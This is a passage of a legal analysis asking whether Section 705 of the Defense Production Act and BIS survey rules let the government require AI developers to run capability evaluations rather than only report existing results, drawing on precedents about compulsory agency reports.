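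The duty to define the scope of the inquiry would also be harder to meet for a test than for a questionnaire. A developer told to "report the results of your evaluations for cyberattacks" has a clear enough instruction, because it knows which evaluations it has run. But "evaluate your model for cyberattacks" leaves almost everything open, from the version of the model to the number of attempts. To get a usable answer, an official would have to specify these details in advance, and the statute contains no guidance on how.

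### Wartime origins and the 1992 changes

The wording of Section 705 predates the Defense Production Act of 1950. Baker traces the Act to Second World War laws that directed industry towards the war effort. The closest match for Section 705 appears to be in the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which gave the President much the same power to obtain information, require reports and inspect property when deciding who should get scarce materials. The Emergency Price Control Act of the same year gave similar powers to the officials who set maximum prices.

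Korean War price controllers also used Section 705. In 1953, Congress added a rule to keep confidential the information that the Office of Price Stabilization had obtained under the section. Officials who set prices need to know a business's prices, costs and stock, which the business either knows or can find by checking its own books and shelves. This history makes the narrow reading more plausible, but it cannot settle the matter, because Congress used general words and did not restrict them to prices or stocks.

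The Act expired in March 1992. On October 23, while it was still out of force, a defense law created a near-copy of Section 705, now 10 U.S.C. 4818. The copy has the same verbs, discretion and two conditions, but it applies to chapters of military law about the defense industrial base. Congress gave it the heading that appears in the U.S. Code, "Data collection authority of President," which suggests that Congress saw these verbs as ways of collecting data. Scientists also "collect" data when they run an experiment, so the heading supports the narrow reading but doesn't settle the question.

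Section 4818 has no expiry date, so the government could still use it if Congress let Section 705 lapse. But it would be a poor substitute when dealing with AI, because its own definition of "national defense" is much narrower, leaving out homeland security and critical infrastructure, and it lacks the 2003 sentence on industry studies. It also uses the same verbs as Section 705, so the government would have the same problem over testing.

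Five days after creating Section 4818, Congress revived the Act itself through the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, which took effect retroactively from March. This law raised the maximum fine under Section 705 from $1,000 to $10,000 but did not change what the government could demand. Elsewhere, it provided for the "testing and qualification" of products that companies had developed with Title III money. The tests would take place at the company's request, and the agency that required them would have to pay. So when Congress wanted to provide for testing in the law that revised Section 705, it said so explicitly and specified who would pay.

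The 1992 law also created a government database on the defense industry, which prompted President George H. W. Bush's remark about inappropriate intrusion in peacetime. Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, said agencies were not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods to fill the database without the President's specific approval, and would instead ask companies to provide the information voluntarily. The statement expressly allowed agencies to keep using Section 705 for other programs under the Act. Baker and LawAI both quote the remark as a more general warning about Section 705, which is much broader than the point Bush made.

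Bush's signing statement is poor evidence that peacetime surveys are unlawful, because he accepted that the government had the power and chose not to use it for one purpose. It is better evidence of how the executive branch understood Section 705. To show how intrusive the section could be, Bush listed subpoenas, searches of business premises, and orders to keep records and make reports, with jail for people who refused. He did not list orders to carry out experiments, which would have been more intrusive than any of these and would have made his point better. A President's signing statement is not an authoritative guide to what Congress meant in 1950, but this omission by a critic of the power suggests that the executive branch did not understand it to include tests.

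### How the criminal penalty affects doubtful wording

Subsection (c) makes it a crime to willfully fail to do anything that Section 705, or an order under it, requires. Under subsection (d), if a company asks for its information to be confidential, officials may not disclose it unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties, including jail. Confidentiality would make it safer for a developer to hand over the results of a dangerous test, but it does not affect whether the developer has to run one.

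The criminal penalty is relevant because of the rule of lenity. If a criminal statute is still seriously ambiguous after the usual methods of interpretation, the court chooses the meaning that favors the defendant. The reasoning is that people should be able to tell in advance what might send them to prison, and that Congress should decide what is a crime. A developer's lawyer would argue that nobody reading "obtain such information from" would realize that not running an experiment was a crime.

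The rule of lenity can matter even if the government never prosecutes anyone. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), a deportation case, the Supreme Court said that lenity applied because a statute has to mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. A developer could therefore raise the rule if it sued to block an order from BIS, or if BIS asked a court to enforce one.

But courts use lenity only as a tiebreaker, not whenever a lawyer can find two possible meanings. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to let the rule decide a challenge to a wildlife regulation, even though violating the regulation could be a crime. The government would also point out that Section 705 punishes only willful refusals, which gives some protection to a company that honestly misunderstood its duties. That protection would be less useful to a company that received a clear order to run a test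 and chose to ignore it.

A court would probably not need the rule of lenity to decide a case about a large evaluation with human volunteers, because the ordinary meaning of Section 705 already favors the developer. Lenity would matter more in a close case, such as an order to run a short automated benchmark. The government could argue that running the benchmark is hardly more than looking something up, and a judge who found the two readings evenly balanced would have a reason to side with the developer.

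The pending House bill to renew the Act would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also stop the President from using Section 705 to collect sensitive personal information. Neither change would give the government power to order tests.

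## What do the Commerce Department's survey rules expect of a firm that lacks the information?

The Commerce Department's survey rules require a company to answer from what it knows, and sometimes to estimate. A company that lacks the information altogether can say so or ask to be excused. No rule requires it to run a test to find the answer.

The rules are in Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS explained them in a Federal Register preamble (2015). BIS and its predecessors had been running compulsory surveys since the mid-1980s, and Part 702 mostly put their existing practice in writing. Only two members of the public commented on the draft. Neither asked what a company should do if it didn't have an answer, so BIS never had to address the point directly.

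The AI reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have been section 702.7, but part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade*.

### How a survey reaches a company

Before BIS sends a survey, its staff must confirm under section 702.2 that the survey meets Section 705's conditions on scope and duplicate data. BIS then chooses recipients, according to the preamble, by the likelihood that they "will have information relevant to a study". Recipients can include universities, charities and suppliers several steps removed from the finished product.

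This suggests that BIS sees a survey as a way to reach people who already have relevant information. But the preamble describes how BIS chooses recipients, not what they must do. An AI developer is an obvious recipient for a survey about AI, even if it has never run the test BIS is interested in.

The survey comes with an "initial distribution letter" that sets the deadline and explains the survey's main objectives, how the results will help the government and how BIS will keep the answers confidential. The recipient then downloads a spreadsheet and fills it in.

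In *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 statement to the White House budget office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) predicted that nearly all survey recipients would have the information on computer and could retrieve it in the format requested. The statement lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", almost certainly the January 2024 survey, alongside surveys on flu vaccines and older types of computer chip. The prediction is standard wording that BIS wrote with aerospace and defense suppliers in mind, so it is weak evidence of what BIS wanted from AI developers in particular. But BIS did seek approval for its surveys as a group on the basis that companies would be retrieving data.

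### What counts as a complete answer

Section 702.4 requires a "complete and adequate response" by the deadline. An answer is inadequate if it doesn't fit the question or if it gives only a total or average where BIS asked for specifics. For example, a company asked which customers order widget A cannot send its whole customer list. BIS can send an inadequate answer back to the company and set a new deadline.

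Section 702.4's ban on aggregate answers could cause trouble for a developer with poor records. Suppose BIS asks for a model's success rate on each of 50 hacking tasks, and the developer kept only the average. It could recover the separate figures only by running the test again. Read literally, the ban makes the average inadequate, but it covers aggregate information given "in place of" specified information, which most naturally describes a company that has the details and sends something vaguer. If the developer explained that it no longer had the separate figures, it would have a good argument that it had complied.

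A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from answering, either. If a developer hired an outside firm to test its model and received the results, the developer would have to report them even if the contract made them confidential. BIS could also survey the testing firm, because Part 702 covers organizations that research a technology or advise on it.

At the end of the survey, a senior company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge". This wording is only modest evidence that the duty is to report what the company already knows, since an official could just as truthfully certify the results of a test that BIS had ordered. The certification matters more for a developer tempted to invent a score, because the certification page of a recent survey warns that willfully making a false statement to the government is a crime.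 A developer with no score is therefore much safer admitting it.

### When BIS excuses a company

BIS may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the survey's subject, closed more than a year ago, or has operated for less than a year. It may also exempt a company when extenuating circumstances make a response impractical or when answering would take an undue amount of time.

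Lacking information is not on this list, but BIS wrote in the preamble that it generally grants exemptions and extensions when a recipient "lacks information deemed relevant to the survey" or when complying would be unduly burdensome. Most of the listed grounds are rough signs that a company will have little to report. They fit AI imperfectly, since a company less than a year old might have trained a very capable model, but BIS can refuse an exemption in such a case.

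A government lawyer could use these provisions to argue that companies must sometimes obtain information they lack, since otherwise they wouldn't need an exemption. And because BIS "may" grant an exemption, it could presumably refuse one and insist on an answer.

An exemption excuses a company from the whole survey. Without one, even a company that knew nothing useful would have to complete the form, explain what it didn't know and have an official certify the result. If BIS refused an exemption, a developer could still truthfully report that it had run no tests.

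A company can also ask for an extension, usually of no more than two weeks, and can ask again if it needs more time. BIS expects it to be making reasonable progress. The deadline still applies while a request for an extension or exemption is pending, so BIS advises companies to keep working on their answers until they hear back.

### Forecasts in the drug-ingredient survey

Some surveys ask for numbers that the company has never recorded. One is the survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is conducting with the Department of Health and Human Services on active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give drugs their effect. BIS planned to send it to hundreds of manufacturers, distributors, suppliers and customers.

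The form tells recipients to "Respond to every question" and estimates that this will take 20 hours on average. Many questions are about the past, such as how many kilograms of each ingredient a company produced in 2023. Others ask how much the company will produce in 2027, what share of that it will sell in the United States, and how many chemists, technicians and other workers it will employ in 2030. The form also asks the company to rank the problems it expects to face between 2025 and 2030.

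A small manufacturer has to tell BIS how many chemists it will need in 2030, even if it has never thought about the question. This is the best evidence in BIS's practice for a broad reading of Section 705, because the company has to produce a new figure rather than copy one from its files.

A company can forecast its 2027 output from its orders, equipment and plans, without making that output or hiring anybody. Another question asks what percentage of its idle manufacturing space a company could put to use within 12 months, which a manager can estimate without switching on a machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells recipients in *Industrial Base Surveys* that it understands any forecasts to be "speculative" and wants them for aggregate statistics. These answers are compiled information, like an engineer's estimate of how a model would do on a test.

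The survey's questions about quality are closer to red-team testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks companies to list products affected by quality problems in 2023 and 2024, such as biological or metal impurities, and to explain what they did about them. One possible answer is that the company developed a new test. BIS does not ask anyone to test a batch of drugs for the survey. That omission would be stronger evidence about whether a survey can require testing if the industry had no other regulator. Food and Drug Administration rules already require drug manufacturers to control quality and maintain reliable testing laboratories, so BIS could assume that most of the tests had been done.

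BIS is strict about blanks on the form, but a firm can still answer truthfully when it lacks the information. When BIS asks for a company's ten largest customers, it does not accept an empty box or "Not Applicable". A company with only six is supposed to explain this in the comments. Elsewhere, BIS asks for a chemical's scientific name or a drug's brand name only "if known".

BIS could ask AI developers for forecasts in the same way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, recommended this in a comment on the 2024 proposal, and also recommended quarterly interviews of developers' employees. A developer might extrapolate from its earlier models' scores to predict how well the next one will hack. With little data, its honest answer might be "somewhere between 10% and 60%", a range too wide to be much use to an official. The developer could narrow the range by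 running the test, but the drug survey offers no precedent for making a company run an experiment to improve its forecast.

### What happens after a refusal

If a developer ignores a survey, BIS can use section 702.5 to subpoena the information it sought in the survey. If the developer ignores the subpoena too, the government can go to a federal district court in a place where the company resides or does business. BIS cannot run the case on its own, because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act.

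Section 702.5 of BIS's rule refers to a court order requiring the company to "submit the completed survey". But the Act's subpoena clause covers only testimony and documents, so the government would probably need the Act's separate enforcement provision to compel a completed survey. A judge could order an evaluation under that provision only if another part of the Act required the developer to run one.

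A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt, and the judge could fine it until it complies. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a tax case, the Supreme Court accepted that people can defend themselves against civil contempt by showing that they are currently unable to comply. This defense would help a developer ordered to hand over a test report that did not exist. It would help much less against an order to run the test, because a developer with the model and enough computers could do so. The developer would need to challenge that order before contempt proceedings began.

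The government could also prosecute the company, and neither Section 705 nor Part 702 requires a subpoena first. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had willfully failed to comply. That would be fairly easy if it had thrown the survey away, but very hard if it had answered every question and reported that it had no test results.

Part 702 has no procedure for appealing to a more senior official at BIS. A developer that disagreed with a demand could try to negotiate, wait for the government to take it to court, or sue first.

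### Clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act

BIS usually needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it can send a survey. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 requires this approval whenever an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. OMB decides whether the agency needs the information to do its job properly, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. If OMB approves, it issues a control number, which BIS must display on the form.

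BIS has a generic clearance (0694-0119) that lets it send many similar surveys without going through the full clearance process each time. When it asked to extend the clearance in August 2025, it estimated that 28,000 companies a year would each spend 11 hours on a survey, or 308,000 hours in total. It expected most surveys to cover standard subjects such as employment, finances and production, with a few extra questions for particular industries.

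A survey that ordered evaluations would be hard to fit within this clearance. BIS entered "Not applicable" when asked to estimate companies' costs beyond the time spent answering. Evaluations would add such costs, so BIS would probably need a new approval based on a more realistic estimate. The extra hours are a weaker reason to require one, since the drug survey's 20-hour average already exceeds the 8 to 14 hours that BIS gave OMB.

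A company can ignore a survey that lacks a valid OMB control number. The U.S. Code's *Public protection* bars any penalty for failing to answer such a survey, and a company can raise this as a complete defense at any point in a case. The law's definition of "penalty" includes court orders as well as fines. The posted drug survey form has an expiry date of September 30, 2025, so a company that received it after that would want to check whether OMB had extended the clearance.

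This protection might not cover an order to a single developer, because the law requires clearance only for identical demands on at least ten people or companies. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds in its 2024 proposal, so even a survey of every leading developer might fall below ten. However, OMB's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011), presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten, and treat any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as doing so. BIS would therefore need clearance to write a testing requirement into Part 702.

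The Paperwork Reduction Act also contains the word that would be most useful to a government lawyer, "generate." It defines "burden" as the time, effort or money that people spend to "generate, maintain, or provide information" for an agency. OMB's rules add that a collection of information can include a requirement to "obtain" it. The lawyer could argue that Congress knew agencies sometimes make companies create information, and that BIS may do the same if OMB approves.

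Congress has given some agencies the power to order tests, and OMB needs to count the resulting work when they use it. But the definition covers the work that a demand causes, whatever law the agency relies on to make the demand. Counting that work does not authorize the demand, just as the US tax authorities do not make crime legal by requiring people to report income from it. "Generate" also covers ordinary work such as writing a report or estimating output in 2027, so the word would still have a use even if BIS can never order an experiment. OMB's approval removes one obstacle to a survey, but BIS still needs the power to compel answers, which has to come from Section 705.

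### Whether BIS could add a testing requirement

BIS could amend Part 702 by adding a section that requires developers to evaluate their models. It could follow the same steps as in 2015, when it published a draft, invited comments and then issued the final rule. The new section could specify the test conditions, which would solve the problem of vague instructions.

A new section would not solve the problem of authority, because an agency can make binding rules only within the power Congress has given it. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Medicare rule that cut payments to hospitals for care they had already provided. The health department had a general power to make Medicare rules, but Congress had not authorized it to make this kind of rule retroactive. BIS would face the same objection if Section 705 does not cover testing.

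BIS accepted this limit in 2015, when it had to assess whether Part 702 would burden small businesses. It concluded that the rule would not, because the rule required nobody to supply information that the statute did not already require. BIS therefore could not cite Part 702 as proof that companies must run tests.

BIS can change its position, and might argue that Section 705 has allowed testing all along. But the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that courts may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently since soon after Congress passed the law. BIS's new view would come more than 70 years after the Act passed, and after some four decades of surveys built around questionnaires.

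An amendment could still get BIS more information by requiring every developer to report its tests in a standard format. It could also tighten or remove the exemptions, which BIS created and Section 705 does not require, but neither change would make a developer run its model.

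## When have agencies been allowed to make companies produce data they did not keep?

Courts have let agencies make companies produce figures they had never kept, as long as the companies could calculate or estimate them from their own records. In the main example, the government made about 450 large manufacturers break down their profits by line of business, although many didn't keep their accounts that way. No court appears to have let an agency use a general reporting power to make a company run an experiment.

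### Why a reporting power goes further than a subpoena

A subpoena for documents covers only documents that already exist. It usually extends to whatever is in a person's "possession, custody, or control", so a company must search its files honestly but does not have to write a new report. If BIS could only subpoena documents, a developer that had never counted its safety tests could hand over the test reports and leave BIS to count them.

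A power to require reports can reach information that a company has not recorded, because the company has to write an answer. Congress often grants this power alongside the power to subpoena documents. The U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous provisions*, part of a 1978 law on natural gas, lets the President subpoena documents in one clause and require written answers and reports in another. The second clause would add very little if people could answer only with papers they already had.

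The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Isbrandtsen-Moller Co., Inc. v. United States* (1937) by distinguishing the power to require reports from the power to subpoena records. In November 1935, the Secretary of Commerce ordered a shipping company to file a copy or summary of its records for the previous ten weeks, showing each commodity it had carried abroad, the ports, and the rate it had charged. The company argued that the reporting section of the Shipping Act only allowed the Secretary to subpoena records for hearings. The Court disagreed, because another section of the Act already provided for subpoenas and Congress would hardly have granted the same power twice. It also rejected the company's argument that the order was an unreasonable search, since the order did not require the company to let officials see its books.

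BIS could rely on this case, because Section 705 also provides for subpoenas and reports separately. But the shipping company already knew what it had carried and charged, so it only had to copy or summarize its records. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that the Secretary didn't need to hold a hearing first, noting that the order set no duties for the company "as an ocean carrier" and only demanded data. An order to evaluate a model would be harder to describe that way, because the developer would have to test the model before it had any data to file.

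### How much an agency can demand in a report

The leading case on compulsory reports involved salt producers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had ordered twenty of them to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had largely upheld the order. The companies filed reports to show that they had complied. More than four years later, in September 1947, the FTC ordered new reports to check compliance again. Each producer had to file a complete statement of its prices and terms of sale, along with the price lists and freight rates it had used since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, and the government sued to make them report and to collect $100 from each for every day of delay.

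In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government and compared the FTC to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or just to make sure nobody has committed one. The Court said even "official curiosity" could justify a demand for reports if the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant.

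BIS could probably meet two of these conditions. A model's ability to break into computer networks is relevant to protecting critical infrastructure, and BIS could make its demand definite by specifying the tasks and the number of attempts. It would have more trouble showing that the inquiry was within its authority. That depends on what Congress allowed in the agency's statute, so *Morton Salt* is of little help.

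One of the salt companies warned that if the FTC won, it might next tell carmakers to file reports that included automobiles. The U.S. Supreme Court called the example extravagant but agreed, without defining them, that there were limits to what the FTC could demand "in the name of reports". Demanding an automobile is more like demanding a model's weights than demanding a test score, which looks like an ordinary part of a report. A developer would object to the work needed to get the score. So the example shows that an agency can't demand something just by calling it a report, but it doesn't settle whether an agency can demand an evaluation.

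The salt companies objected that the FTC had never before used its reporting power to check compliance with a court decree. The Court replied that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, although long disuse may be a reason to look closely at whether the power exists. BIS could give the same reply to the objection that it had never ordered tests under Section 705. But the Court added that an agency cannot acquire a power by using it without challenge, so the developers' cooperation with the 2024 survey did not expand BIS's authority.

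### What the Line of Business survey asked

The most useful precedent for BIS is a dispute over two FTC surveys in the 1970s, because many of the companies did not have the figures the FTC wanted. The FTC wanted to know which industries earned unusually high or low profits, to decide where to look for antitrust violations. Published accounts were of limited use because companies did not report their results in uniform categories.

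The FTC began work on its Line of Business survey in 1970 and sent a limited version to 345 companies, asking for their 1973 results. It revised the form, held a public hearing with twenty witnesses and, in August 1975, ordered about 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to report on 1974, according to *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit decision that ended the dispute over the survey. The FTC had divided manufacturing into about 260 categories. Each company had to work out which ones it operated in, report its revenues, costs, profits and assets in each, and reconcile the figures with its published accounts.

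The companies objected that their books did not contain these figures, because they did not organize their businesses by the FTC's categories. Suppose a company sells $7 million of paint and $3 million of varnish, and spends $1 million on a headquarters that serves both businesses. Its books record the $1 million but not how much of it belongs to paint. If the company divides the cost by sales, paint's share is $700,000. If it divides the cost by number of workers, and half of them make paint, paint's share is $500,000. The choice of method alone changes paint's reported profit by $200,000.

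An official also had to certify that the form was accurate. The companies argued that nobody could safely certify such figures unless the company rebuilt its accounts. The FTC refused a request from 180 of them to withdraw the orders.

A second survey, the Corporate Patterns Report, asked about 1,100 companies for the value of the goods they had shipped in 1972, broken down by the Census Bureau's product classes. After 390 companies objected, the FTC dropped the requirement that each company rank itself in every product category, because it was too burdensome. It kept the rest and went to court to enforce both surveys.

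### How the courts answered the companies

The companies had some reason to expect success, because a federal judge in Delaware had granted a preliminary injunction to companies that challenged the 1973 orders. The judge concluded that the FTC was in effect prescribing how those companies should keep their business records. An appeals court reversed that decision on other grounds, and the FTC later stopped enforcing the 1973 orders so it could concentrate on the new ones.

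In April 1977, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected most of the companies' arguments in *In re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation*. The companies had claimed that the FTC could require reports only in investigations connected with law enforcement, not to collect general statistics. Judge Flannery found nothing in the FTC Act to support this. The Act allowed the FTC to require "annual or special" reports in whatever form it chose, and the companies admitted that the surveys were at least indirectly connected with law enforcement. Flannery accepted that "some limit may exist" to the power but did not think the surveys came near it.

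The judge also rejected the argument that the FTC was telling companies how to keep their books. The surveys covered past years, so no change in bookkeeping could affect the answers, and the FTC accepted certain estimates. A company might change its accounts in case the FTC repeated the survey, but that would be its own choice.

The remaining issue was the cost of complying with the Line of Business survey. A lawyer for the companies put it at "millions" of dollars for some of them. The FTC estimated an average of $24,000, with a range from under $10,000 to as much as $100,000 for certain large conglomerates, assuming that companies would use estimates where the form allowed. Judge Flannery doubted the companies' figure but wanted more evidence, so he let them submit sworn statements from five companies. He invited all five witnesses to testify in June 1977, and the companies sent two. He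 concluded that even the companies' most extravagant figures were trivial compared with their operating budgets.

By the time the case reached the D.C. Circuit, the companies had stopped disputing the FTC's power to conduct the surveys. Their lawyer told the judges that they objected only to the FTC's unfair use of that power. One of their main arguments was that the FTC should have followed the formal procedure for making rules, because the survey would change how companies kept their accounts.

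The court rejected this argument in 1978 and gave the companies 30 days to comply. Under the survey's instructions, companies could give estimates or incomplete information when they lacked the underlying data, and they "need not develop new accounting systems" or substantially rework their data processing. The court therefore saw no basis for the claim that companies could not answer from their existing records.

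### What BIS could take from the survey

After the Line of Business case, a company can't refuse to answer a survey just because its accounts do not contain the figure. Suppose BIS asks how much computing power a developer used last year to test for biological risks, and the developer recorded only the total for all its research. The developer would still have to divide up that total, using engineers' schedules or another reasonable basis, and explain its method. Section 705 is broad enough to support a similar demand, since it also lets the government require reports and does not limit them to figures from a company's books.

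The case gives much less support to a testing mandate. The companies had conceded the FTC's power, so the appeals court did not have to decide how far it went. The court also relied on the fact that companies could give estimates or leave gaps. The FTC did not demand anything comparable to a testing mandate. An example would have been an order to stop making varnish for a month to see how much the headquarters cost without it, which might have given the FTC a better figure than any accounting rule.

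The case would make it hard for developers to object to an evaluation because of its cost. A company that claims a demand is too burdensome has to show that complying threatens to disrupt or unduly hinder its normal operations. A developer with annual costs of $1 billion could hardly show that for a $1 million evaluation, which would raise its costs by 0.1%. It might have a stronger objection if BIS ordered dozens of tests on every version of a model, or a test that took its best engineers away from other work for months. But the burden matters only if the agency has the power to make the demand, so if Section 705 does not cover experiments, BIS cannot order even a cheap one.

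The courts did not require the FTC to show that the survey was worth its cost. The GAO, the congressional auditing agency that had to clear the form, later approved the survey for a fourth time, covering the 1977 financial year, but said the FTC needed to begin comparing the program's benefits with its costs.

### Whether a company has to investigate itself

The decision most helpful to a developer is *United States v. St. Regis Paper Company* (1960), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The FTC was investigating whether St. Regis had broken antitrust law by acquiring other companies, and sent St. Regis and its subsidiaries nine orders for special reports. Judge Ryan accepted that the FTC could use its reporting power in such an investigation, but he found more than two dozen questions in the orders vague. In one, the FTC asked St. Regis to describe changes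 in the "character and scope" of a subsidiary's operations, and Ryan wanted to know whether it meant sales, production, promotion or staff.

He wrote that these questions rested on the assumption that the FTC could make a company "investigate itself", and he held that it could not. When the FTC asked for statistics, it had to accept those that the company kept in the regular course of business or had readily available. It could not ask for opinions. He refused to enforce the defective questions and ordered St. Regis to answer the other outstanding ones.

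If other courts followed Judge Ryan's decision, a testing mandate would almost certainly fail. A developer that runs an evaluation is investigating its own product, and a score that does not exist yet is neither a regular business record nor readily available. But his decision has had little influence on this point. An appeals court upheld the order to comply and reversed his refusal to impose penalties. In 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC was entitled to the company's own copies of its census reports, but Congress overturned that result the following year. When the manufacturers relied on Judge Ryan's decision in 1977, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that neither higher court had endorsed what he said about records outside the regular course of business.

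His rule is also hard to reconcile with the Line of Business case, in which companies had to produce statistics they did not keep. The two decisions are compatible only if an estimate counts as "readily available". A strict ban on asking for opinions would also cast doubt on many of BIS's questions, such as how many chemists a drug company will employ in 2030.

Judge Ryan objected mainly to the vagueness of the FTC's demands. Because St. Regis faced penalties of $100 a day on each of two orders, he thought the demands had to be "crystal clear". A developer could not raise that objection if BIS gave it exact instructions for a benchmark. It could still quote the sentence about a company investigating itself, which another judge might find persuasive but no court would have to follow.

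### Court decisions on Section 705

The known decisions on what Section 705 lets officials demand arose under the Korean War price controls, and none settles whether officials can demand information a company does not already have. All three cases below began when a business refused to let the Office of Price Stabilization see its sales records.

In *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (1952), officials wanted a company's sales invoices from December 1950 onwards. The company argued that Section 705 was unconstitutional and that officials could get what they needed from other firms in the trade. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York upheld the section under the Fourth Amendment and ordered the company to produce the invoices, because nobody else had a complete record of their contents. The company already had the invoices, and price regulations required it to keep them,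 so the order did not make it create data. A government lawyer might still compare the case to that of an unreleased AI model that only its developer can test.

The Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953) contains the broadest reading of Section 705. Officials had spent about ten days examining a Seattle car dealer's records when they proposed to microfilm them. The dealer refused and stopped cooperating, so the officials subpoenaed its records of new car sales over the previous fifteen months. The dealer objected, among other things, that officials had no power to copy documents. Section 705 mentioned copies only where a business supplied them in place of its originals, whereas the price control law of the Second World War had expressly allowed officials to make their own.

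The court thought this absurd, because investigators could then look at hundreds of documents but would have to memorize the figures. It concluded that Section 705 gives the President discretion over "the means of investigation as well as the subjects". A government lawyer defending a testing mandate would quote this phrase, and could add that the court had allowed officials to do something the section did not expressly authorize.

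The argument has some force, but copying is very different from testing. The Ninth Circuit called copying a "usual and indispensable" part of an investigation, and the officials needed it to use documents they already had a right to see. They could do the copying themselves, whereas an evaluation is a separate project that the developer would have to carry out. The court's final order also covered only records in the dealer's possession, custody or control, so the dealer did not have to work anything out.

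The dealer in *Westside Ford* also complained that officials had defined the scope of their investigation too broadly, since it covered every new car sale. The court replied that the rules could be broken in so many ways that officials could not be expected to know in advance what they would find. It thought Congress had required them to define the scope mainly to stop aimless investigations, and that they did not have to send the definition to the dealer. A developer would therefore probably lose if it argued only that BIS had defined its inquiry too loosely. It could still object under *Morton Salt* that the instructions for a test were too vague to follow.

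In *Wockner v. United States* (1954), which involved another Seattle car dealer, the Ninth Circuit followed *Westside Ford* on most points. The dealer also relied on a 1952 amendment that excused businesses from furnishing reports about sales below the legal maximum price if they certified that they had made such sales. The court held that Congress meant to relieve businesses of filing reports, not to end officials' power to inspect records. The court therefore treated reports and inspections as separate burdens, but neither the amendment nor the case involved a business that did not have the information requested.

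*Wockner* also bears on what would happen if Congress let the Act expire. Price controls had ended in April 1953, but the court enforced the inspection almost a year later because it thought the government might still be able to prosecute old violations. This supports the view that officials can use Section 705 to finish an investigation after the rules they are enforcing have lapsed. It doesn't show that they could do so if Section 705 had also lapsed, since the court noted that the investigative powers were still in effect.

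### Estimates in other compulsory surveys

Other agencies that conduct compulsory surveys have powers similar to BIS's, and they commonly accept estimates. In its economic censuses, the Census Bureau can require companies to answer to the best of their knowledge. When Congress amended the census law in 1962, officials explained that companies kept their accounts in different ways and often did not have final figures in time, so the Bureau encouraged them to use estimates and approximations. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Bureau's form for manufacturers in the 1970s accepted any estimates that were "substantially accurate".

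The FTC was stricter than the Census Bureau about the same figures. Its Corporate Patterns form allowed estimates only where a company did not have the data, and a company official had to certify the answers. Some companies told the court that the figures they had given the Census Bureau were not reliable enough to certify. They could send the FTC better figures. Neither agency required a company without the data to measure anything.

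The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce Department agency that calculates national income, surveys American companies with operations abroad and foreign-owned companies in the United States. The government can legally require these companies to keep relevant records and submit reports, much as it can under Section 705. The bureau asks for some details that companies' accounts do not normally contain, and it accepts reasonable estimates of them. For example, a company that knows its total research spending but not how much went to a particular activity can estimate that amount by dividing up the total.

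A 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners came closer to asking for a physical measurement. The Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, wanted to know how much electricity the miners' many computers used. It relied on a 1974 law that requires major energy users to make information and reports available. In January, it obtained emergency approval for the compulsory survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

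Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in a federal court in Texas. They argued that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment period. The judge temporarily blocked the survey in February, and in March the agency agreed to end it and destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was about how the agency had obtained approval for the survey, so the court never had to decide what a miner would have to do if it did not know its electricity use. Most miners could presumably have found out from their utility bills.

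None of these surveys appears to have required a company to install a meter or take a measurement it would not otherwise have taken. Some environmental laws let agencies order companies to install monitoring equipment, but Congress granted that power expressly.

### Whether testing a model is like reading a meter

A company that divides its headquarters costs between paint and varnish produces a new number that depends on the method it chooses, as does a developer that runs an evaluation. But once the company has chosen a method, it can calculate the number from figures it already has, while a developer that has chosen its tasks and tools still has to run the model to get a score.

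The government's best reply is that a developer can test its own model as easily as a cryptocurrency miner can measure its own electricity use. Suppose a miner has never recorded how much electricity one of its sites uses, though the site has a meter. Reading the meter today and again in a month would produce new information, yet few judges would sympathize with a miner that refused to do it. A developer likewise owns its model and computers and needs nobody's permission to use them. A short program could ask the model a thousand multiple-choice questions and grade the answers.

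This comparison helps the government's case more than a crash test or a factory running at full capacity would. An evaluation does not damage the model, and the developer can usually keep serving customers while it runs. The computers also do much the same work to answer a thousand test questions as to answer a thousand customers.

But a meter records what the miner is already doing, while an evaluation makes the model do something it would not otherwise do, such as trying to break into a simulated network. A closer equivalent would be ordering the miner to switch on every machine to measure the site's maximum electricity use, much like ordering a steel mill to run at full capacity.

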